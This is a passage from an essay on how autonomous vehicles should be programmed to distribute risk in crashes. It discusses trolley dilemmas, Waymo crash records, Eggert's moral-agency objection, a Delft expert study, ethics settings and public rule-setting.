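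The van's brakes have failed but its steering works, so neither argument applies to it. However, its designers could also make brake failures rarer. The novelist Dorothy Allison made a similar point about choosing whom to save with a single lifeboat, when she asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. In 100 failures, a van that always goes straight would kill 24 people on average, and one that always goes left would kill 20. Changing the rule therefore saves four lives, while halving the number of failures saves 12 even if the van keeps going straight. The van would still need a rule for the 50 failures that remain.

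Geoff Keeling, who criticised Leben's algorithm, defends the dilemmas as idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics. They can help people work out what matters to them even if they never occur on the road. This is a reasonable defence of using the dilemmas to test principles, but it gives manufacturers no reason to spend money on crash rules before better brakes.

### How often driverless cars face such choices

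The best recent evidence comes from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a Waymo with no safety driver and either injured someone or set off an airbag. None of the crash descriptions mentions a choice between people. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24, somebody ran into it from another direction. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the other four.

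The closest case to such a choice was in Phoenix, where a Waymo braked and changed lanes because a dog had run into the road, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo may have spared the dog at some risk to the people behind it, but the description doesn't show whether its software weighed the dog's safety against theirs.

Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in those seven months, but that distance is too short to settle the matter. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so a dilemma that arose once in 12 billion miles would still arise about 1,000 times a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing one in 100 million miles is below 1%. Finding none in that distance can rule out only rates above roughly three per 100 million miles, or 360,000 dilemmas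 a year worldwide.

Crash reports also don't record which alternatives the software considered, and they leave out dilemmas that ended without a crash. Other companies reveal less. Tesla, for example, redacts the account of events from its reports. China publishes no crash data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but also that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

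Company statements have focused on total deaths. At a technology conference in 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. In *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), Streetsblog objected to the terms of that discussion and asked why people debate whose death is acceptable instead of creating a future in which no one dies on the road.

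The crash records do support the critics on speed. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, faster than a human driver could have. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replies that calling such a crash unavoidable ignores how a careful driver would have responded to the risk beforehand. The reported speeds support Koopman's point. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started below about 16 miles an hour would have stopped before reaching the child, and the limit in the school zone, which began 40 feet away, was 15.

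### What is lost when a machine does the harming

The moral objection would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that a decision about whom to harm should be made by an agent who can recognise what is morally at stake, reason about it and want to get it right. Such a decision should be difficult, and a person who felt nothing when sacrificing someone would be missing something important. Today's task-specific systems have none of these capacities. Eggert thinks people owe it to one another not to hand moral judgements to agents that cannot want to do right, and that this is also why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a judge.

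Eggert raises a second problem about the victim. A reckless driver who hits a woman wrongs her, but if the wind sets a trolley rolling and it hits her, she is merely unlucky. Being hit by an autonomous vehicle fits neither description well, because she had a right not to be harmed but the machine had no duties to breach. Often the designers will have wronged her, but if the system acts independently enough, perhaps no one has. A company could still owe her compensation without being to blame, but there might be nobody who could answer for a wrong.

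Eggert doesn't regard either loss as decisive. If autonomous vehicles greatly reduced deaths, it would be perverse to prefer more deaths just so that someone was at fault for each one. She also leaves open which decisions require an agent with moral understanding.

It's hard to see how a person in the van could supply that understanding at the moment of the crash. An officer with one second to act would follow a reflex. The people who wrote the rule had months to consider it and could care about getting it right, so a written rule may reflect more moral judgement than a human swerve. Eggert's best reply is that no rule anticipates everything. If the offender had run into the road to pull the bystander clear, a person might see that at once, but software given only the labels "offender" and "bystander" would miss it. This is a strong objection to crude labels, but much of it doesn't apply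 to a rule that ignores labels.

Requiring a person to decide is more practical when there is time. A police robot outside a locked room can wait for an order, and so can many armed drones, which is why human control is central to the UN's talks on autonomous weapons. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a car design that sets out which values come first in which conditions and when the car should hand a decision to its passenger or a fleet manager. Handing over a decision could work for choosing between punctuality and fuel, but not when the brakes fail. People who only supervise a machine also tend to stop paying attention.

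### Distributing risk without meaning to

A designer who refuses to write a crash rule still determines what the vehicle does in a crash. If the software can only stay in its lane and brake, the van goes straight and exposes all three people to an 8% risk. That may be the right choice, but the designer has to defend it. If each person's risk straight ahead were 40%, the van would still go straight, with 1.2 expected deaths instead of the 0.2 expected from going left.

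A driverless car can shift risk onto the people behind it by stopping, even though stopping is usually the cautious choice. In October 2025 a Waymo that wasn't cleared for motorways took a wrong turn onto one near San Francisco and stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, a car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

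Himmelreich thinks ordinary driving is full of ethical choices, such as how fast to approach a crossing with a blocked view. A human driver judges this by feel, and one driver's habits make little difference. Software needs a specific rule, which applies to every car that runs it. Suppose a fleet approaches such crossings a million times a day, and slowing down adds two seconds each time but cuts the chance of a serious injury from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million. Over a year, slowing down prevents about 18 serious injuries and adds about 200,000 hours to passengers' journeys. The speed setting therefore determines how much pedestrians' safety counts against passengers' time, even though no single drive up to a crossing looks like a choice between people.

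The conflict is sharper for emergency vehicles. In 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose programmers had to decide whether it should always rush dying patients to hospital, even if it would sometimes hit pedestrians. Programmers of a self-driving police van face a milder version of this choice whenever they set its speed for an urgent call.

Liability costs can also create a ranking by wealth that nobody intended. In American law, the damages for a death depend partly on the victim's income, so Himmelreich warns that manufacturers have an incentive to make their vehicles drive more carefully in rich areas. If a death costs the company $4 million in one district and $1 million in another, a planner that minimises the company's costs will give a risk of death in the second district a quarter of the weight it gives the same risk in the first, even if the software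 never refers to wealth.

### The cyclist and the double yellow line

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied one of these ordinary choices. They interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, comfort and efficiency.

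The experts then watched a video in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. The team asked the experts what would happen next and why.

Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Only one, a specialist in the legal side of automated vehicles, said it *should* stay there. Several thought it should cross the lines to overtake, because a car crawling behind a cyclist holds up traffic, frustrates its passenger and may make the cyclist nervous. Others expected the passenger to take the wheel and overtake. Across the interviews, experts put safety first and thought obeying traffic rules mattered only as long as it didn't conflict too badly with other aims.

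Most of these experts would sometimes break the rule, which is a problem for the proposal that engineers should stick to safe driving and traffic rules. Putting safety first doesn't settle the case either. One expert thought staying behind the cyclist was safer because it avoided a risky manoeuvre, and another thought overtaking was safer because it kept traffic flowing. Staying behind puts more of the risk on the cyclist and the drivers following, while overtaking puts more on the passenger and anyone who appears in the opposite lane, so someone still has to decide whose safety comes first.

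The study is small, and its findings about what the car should do are its weakest. In the questions about the video, experts were asked for predictions, so those who said what the car ought to do were volunteering an opinion. The paper also cites one expert both as an advocate of strict rule-following and as one of those who would let the car cross the lines. The study is better evidence of which reasons specialists consider relevant than of how many hold each view. None of its 13 categories ranks people by occupation or past conduct. In the fairness category, experts asked for equal treatment of pedestrians and passengers, and for extra protection for vulnerable road users.

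### Rules that outsiders can inspect

Software has an advantage over a driver's reflexes because other people can examine it before anyone gets hurt. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* rejects trolley cases but argues that people should question the engineers who chose a system's objectives and the trade-offs between them. A regulator could read the weights in a planner like the one from Munich and ask why it gives equality so little weight.

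This advantage disappears if nobody writes the rule down. According to Teslarati, Tesla trains a single neural network that runs from the sensors to the controls. The company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says its cars "are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and learn human values from human driving. His first claim contradicts the idea that cars never face such choices. His second claim raises a concern, because a network that copies human drivers may also copy their bias in yielding to pedestrians. Regulators can still run swap tests on the network from outside, but they can't read its priorities as they could read a weight in a written rule. Eggert's objection is also strongest here, since no person has made the judgement that the machine carries out.

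### Who may set the rule

Manufacturers now set the priority rules where the law does not. They know the most about their cars, but they also want to please buyers and limit their liability, and pedestrians are not their customers.

The lawyers Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor would give the decision, and the burden of it, to the passenger through an "ethical knob" with settings from altruistic to egoistic. The proposal has some merit, because people are normally permitted to put their own lives first. But Eggert points out that a state must value all its citizens' lives equally, so it may have to forbid a car from prioritizing its passenger's life even where she could permissibly do so herself. The knob also suits private cars better than robotaxis, whose passengers do not own the car and ride in it only briefly. In a police van, it would let the officer decide how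 much risk a bystander faces.

Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, discusses whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings". Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that they should, because personal settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma like the one over which cars people would buy. Some invented figures illustrate this by giving one woman's yearly risk of dying in traffic, in chances per million, if she sometimes rides and sometimes walks.

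| Her car's setting | Everyone else's cars are impartial | Everyone else's cars put passengers first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial | 4 | 6 |
| Passenger first | 3 | 5 |

Whatever other people do, a car owner is safer if her own car puts her first. Everyone else can reason the same way, so they all end up with a risk of 5. A mandatory impartial setting would lower it to 4, which no owner can achieve alone, however public-spirited she is.

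The argument depends on people's risks being fairly similar. Someone who spends all day in a heavy car and hardly walks might lose more from the mandatory setting than she gains, while a pedestrian who never rides gains from it and gives up nothing. The case for one setting therefore has to appeal to the equal claims of people who can't buy protection, as well as to mutual advantage. Self-interest restrains a police force even less, because residents have no vans of their own that could endanger officers.

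If one rule must bind everybody, a public body has to choose it. Himmelreich considers this a political problem, because people will keep disagreeing about the right answer but still have to share the roads. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a researcher's view that the existing social contract around driving should also govern automated vehicles. That contract would settle many ordinary cases, but it leaves much to drivers' discretion, as the case of the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines shows.

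The most defensible arrangement is for the legislature to decide whether anyone's claim may count for less and on what grounds, as Germany's parliament did for personal features. A regulator can then set risk limits, change them as crash data accumulate and test each new version of the software. Manufacturers would choose how to meet the limits, and owners could adjust comfort and route but not how much weight the software gives to other people's lives. For the police van, the city's elected representatives would have to vote on any priority for officers before the force bought the van, and the regulator could check the software with the swap test.
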